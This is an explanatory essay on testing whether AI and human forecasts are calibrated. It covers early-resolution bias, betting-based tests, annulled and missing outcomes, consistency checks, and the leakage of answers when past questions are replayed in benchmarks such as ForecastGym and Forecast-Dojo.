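A question such as "Will X happen by the end of December?" can resolve yes on any day of the year, but it can resolve no only at the deadline. Suppose a calibrated system gives 20 percent to each of 100 independent questions of this kind on January 1, and the risk is constant through the year. The chance that an event has not happened after three months is 0.8^0.25, or about 94.6 percent, so about five questions have resolved yes by the end of March and none has resolved no.

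A bettor who tests the resolved questions with q = 0.4 doubles her capital on every yes. After five yeses she has 32, and she rejects a calibrated system as underconfident. This is almost certain to happen before the deadline, because about 20 of the events will occur in the year. If she had waited for all the outcomes, with 20 yes and 80 no, she would have ended with about 0.0001.

The bias depends on the question's wording. "Will the ceasefire last until December?" can resolve "no" early but "yes" only at the deadline, so the early results would make the same forecaster look overconfident.

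An analyst may select forecasts using only facts available beforehand, a rule Henzi and Ziegel also apply when they compare forecasters. Using only resolved questions breaks this rule, because nobody knew on January 1 which questions would resolve by March.

The simplest fix is to count every question at its deadline, even if its outcome was known earlier. This delays the test by up to the full length of the questions. The analyst can reject earlier only if the open questions can no longer change the result. In the example, this requires 33 yes outcomes, because the capital would then exceed 20 even if the other 67 events never happened.

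She can avoid the wait if the system revises its forecasts. The bettor buys tickets at the first stated probability p and values them three months later at p′, which is the system's new probability or, if the question has resolved, its outcome. Her factor is

1 + (q − p)/(p(1 − p)) × (p′ − p).

If the forecasts are right, the expected value of the updated forecast p′ is the original forecast p, so the bet is fair. If the risk is constant over time, the forecast for a question still open after three months should have fallen from 20 to 15.4 percent. Each such question multiplies the bettor's capital by about 0.943. After 95 of them and five that resolved yes, she has about 0.12 times her starting capital, so the test does not reject the calibrated system.

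This version tests the revisions as well as the original forecasts. If the system left all the open questions at 20 percent, the bettor would again have 32 and reject calibration. That rejection would be correct, because the old and new probabilities can't both be right, but the error would be that the system didn't update.

If a system states only one probability per question, the evaluator has no revisions to use. She could calculate what the probability should be each month by assuming a constant risk, but she would then also be testing that assumption. The assumption would be wrong for an event that can happen only at a summit in December, because its probability should not fall before then.

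### Missing, disputed and annulled outcomes

Some outcomes stay unknown because a data source shuts down, a question's criteria turn out to be ambiguous, or the people who run the platform can't agree. It is safest to assume the outcome that is worse for the bettor. Her recorded capital is then never higher than it would be with the true outcomes, so the false alarm rate stays below α no matter why the outcomes are missing.

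When the system states 90 percent and the tester bets with q = 0.8, a true claim is the worse outcome for her and multiplies her capital by 0.889. Counting twenty missing outcomes as true therefore reduces her capital to about a tenth. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, she needs about 53 further outcomes to make up the loss. If more than 27 percent of all outcomes are missing, her capital shrinks on average, and she will probably never reject this system.

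Few figures exist on how often questions end this way. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. One was cancelled and five were still unsettled when the team scored the rest. Treating all six as the worse outcome would roughly halve the bettor's capital in the example. Rates are probably higher elsewhere, because Tao and colleagues used a language model to remove questions with vague rules before the collection began.

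When a platform annuls a question, it declares that there is no outcome. The natural treatment is to drop the question, which leaves the capital unchanged. This is fair if the chance of annulment doesn't depend on how the question would have resolved, as when rain cancels a tennis match.

Dropping questions biases the test when one answer leads to more annulments than the other. Suppose claims given a probability of 0.9 are correct 90 percent of the time, but the platform annuls 20 percent of the true ones and only 2 percent of the false ones. Among the questions that remain, the share of true claims is

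0.9 × 0.8/(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.88.

A bettor who knew this would need about 1,450 questions to reject the calibrated system, so the bias matters mainly in long records.

Annulled questions can distort the record more for rare events, because surprising events can provoke arguments about whether they met the criteria, while uneventful years rarely do. If a risk is really 2 percent and the platform annuls half of the questions on which the event happened, the remaining record shows a frequency of about 1 percent. A system that forecasts 1 percent would then look calibrated, even though it understates the risk by half.

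When a question's outcome is disputed, an analyst can calculate the capital under both possible rulings and reject calibration only if it passes 20 under each. She can also state in the question that the outcome is whatever the platform rules. This settles every dispute, but the system then has to forecast how the platform will rule as well as the event itself.

Readers can check whether annulments were selective only if the record keeps the annulled questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) keeps them in its comparison of expert, community and AI forecasts about American politics. It labels each question with the date Metaculus recorded its resolution or annulment, not the date of the event. An analyst needs the recorded date to avoid choosing bets using outcomes that were not yet available, and the event date to exclude any forecast a system made after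 the event but before Metaculus recorded it.

### Distant, rare and conditional events

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem for forecasts about 2050. Today's systems will be long out of service by then, and questions about that year will share the same 24 years of history, so their errors may well be related. Even for a single forecast, there is a limit to how much an outcome can show. Whatever q the bettor chooses, one outcome multiplies her capital by at most

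1/p if the event happens, and 1/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose a system gives a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe by 2050. A bettor who starts with 1 can end with at most 1.11 if the catastrophe doesn't happen and at most 10 if it does. Both are below the threshold of 20, so neither outcome can lead us to reject the forecast at the 5 percent level. Checking once a year doesn't help, because the small gains from years without a catastrophe multiply to the same 1.11.

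The same arithmetic limits comparisons between forecasters. If one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe within 25 years and another gives 10 percent, 25 years without a catastrophe would favour the first by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. That result hardly distinguishes between the two forecasts, even though they could justify very different policies.

Forecasts of a repeated risk can be tested in principle, but if the forecast is 0.1 percent a year and the true risk is zero, collecting the 3,000 outcomes mentioned earlier would take 3,000 years.

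Conditional questions also produce no outcome when their condition isn't met. For the question "If the treaty is signed, will the border open within a year?", the stated probability applies only if the treaty is signed, so it is valid to drop the question if it isn't. But if the conditions hold for only one question in ten, the bettor needs about 670 questions to get 67 outcomes.

Passing a calibration test on conditional questions is little evidence that a system can predict what would happen if somebody chose to make the condition true. For example, governments may sign treaties mainly when relations are already improving. A system can then be calibrated on the treaties they signed and still be wrong about what signing the rejected ones would have led to. Testing those forecasts would require making at least some of the decisions at random.

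### Short-dated questions on the same subject

Analysts can't test distant forecasts directly, but they can test the same forecasters on questions about the next few years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast long-term threats to humanity between June and October 2022, including those from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

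These errors show that the groups misjudged the pace of two technologies over about three years, which is a reason to doubt longer forecasts that rely on the same views of those technologies. For AI, the errors suggest that expected dates for advanced systems were too late. They don't show whether the stated risks of catastrophe were too low, because those risks also depend on safety measures, politics and other matters that the short-term questions may not cover.

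The number of independent errors is also uncertain, because one surprise about AI could affect the answers to several questions. Even with 38 unrelated questions, a bettor testing a forecaster who says 90 percent and is right 80 percent of the time would typically end with only about 5 times the starting stake.

Even if the groups had passed, their long-range forecasts would still be open to doubt. A forecaster can learn how fast test scores rise from a few years of data, but has no record of human extinctions to learn from. Short-range questions are most useful when a stated argument links them to the long-range forecast. If a forecaster expects a catastrophe only after AI systems reach a certain ability, testing her forecasts of that ability checks one step of her argument.

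### Consistency checks

Another option needs no outcomes. Paleka and co-authors score forecasters before resolution by testing whether their predictions on related questions are consistent. For example, an event that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050, so the later deadline can't have the lower probability. If a system assigns 30 percent to 2040 and 25 percent to 2050, the bettor sells a ticket on the first and buys one on the second, collecting 0.05 immediately. Whenever she has to pay out on the first ticket, she receives the same amount on the second, so she can't lose.

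The same check works for conditional forecasts. Suppose a system gives a treaty a 50 percent chance, and puts the risk of war at 10 percent with the treaty and 30 percent without it. Its overall probability of war should be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 20 percent. If it gives 12 percent instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

Unless rounding explains it, a failure of this kind is certain in a way that no result based on outcomes can be. For example, a system that reports multiples of 5 percent might give three equally likely candidates 35 percent each, for a total of 105 percent. But the failure doesn't show which number is wrong. It also refutes only claim (d), where the available information includes the system's other answers. The frequency of outcomes could still match each stated probability.

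A system can easily pass a consistency check if it takes all its answers from one bad model. One system might give an event a 1 percent chance of happening by 2040 and 2 percent by 2050, while another might give it 40 and 60 percent. Both pairs are consistent, so the check can't show which is more accurate.

A bettor can also check whether a forecast for 2050 drifts in a predictable direction, which a good forecast should not do. But even a steady drift can provide only weak evidence. If a system raises its forecast by one percentage point every month for two years, from 20 to 44 percent, a bettor who puts all her money on a further rise every month ends with only 44/20, or 2.2, times her starting capital. A system that never changes its forecast passes this check until the question resolves.

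### Replaying past questions

The third option is to give a system old questions with only the information available at the time, then compare its forecasts with the known outcomes. This provides hundreds of outcomes in a day, but it is difficult to keep the answers out of the information the system receives.

Tao and colleagues measured how often web searches leak the outcomes of forecasting questions. They repeated the original searches for 60 resolved questions, using the search services' own filters to exclude pages from after the forecast date. Depending on the service, the filtered results all but stated the outcome for 43 to 92 percent of the questions. Most pages carried no date, and some were originally previews of an event, which their publishers later replaced with the final score.

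The leaks greatly improved the forecasts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 when it used results that Tao and colleagues had saved before the outcomes were known. When it used filtered results retrieved from two services after settlement, its scores were 0.137 and 0.080.

A leak can hide overconfidence. Suppose a system always says 90 percent and would be right 80 percent of the time without the leak. If the search reveals the answers to 60 percent of the questions and the system gets all of those right, its accuracy rises to 92 percent. A pass is therefore almost no evidence of calibration, and a rejection for underconfidence may be due to the leak. A rejection for overconfidence is more informative, because the system was overconfident even with access to leaked answers.

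*ForecastGym* solves the search problem by saving the results from four search services every two days while a question is open. Later systems read these saved results, so they can't choose their own searches. Somebody also has to collect each new batch before the events happen.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles for 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. Systems can freely search articles dated up to the forecast date. This allows more natural research and a much larger set of questions, but it depends on the articles being dated correctly.

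Neither method removes what a model learned in training. Tao and colleagues rank only models released before the questions opened, which avoids most of this problem but rules out replays for newer models. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's knowledge to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but acknowledge that this can't prove the model had seen nothing relevant.

The choice of questions can also bias a replay. Tao and colleagues left out questions that the market priced below 10 percent or above 90 percent at the start, which is legitimate because those prices were known in advance. Ye and colleagues removed events whose actual outcome the market had priced as nearly certain. That makes sense for a benchmark of interesting questions, but it would invalidate a calibration test. If a calibrated system whose forecasts match the market's makes 1,000 claims at 97 percent, about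 970 will be correct. A filter that removes nine tenths of the correct claims and none of the 30 wrong ones would make the system appear to be right only 76 percent of the time.

*Forecast-Dojo* also requires each event in its evaluation set to open and close between March and the end of May 2026. If "close" means the actual resolution rather than the planned deadline, the early-resolution bias returns. A question opened in April with a December deadline would enter the set only if it resolved by the end of May, and most such questions resolve early because the answer is yes. A model could use this pattern to guess the answer without knowing the subject.

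When the evidence is clean, a replay can expose real miscalibration. In *ForecastGym*, events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5 percent chance happened 38 percent of the time. In one case, the model applied undated pages about a 2018 win to an upcoming match. A bettor who knew the 38 percent frequency would need about six independent questions to reject calibration. But the 614 sets of evidence cover only 150 questions, and forecasts made on different dates for the same question again count as one unit.

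The average forecast of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market, but much worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The calibration result is encouraging for questions that close within two weeks and use searches that somebody else has planned. It does not show how well the same models are calibrated when they do their own research, or when the question is about 2050.
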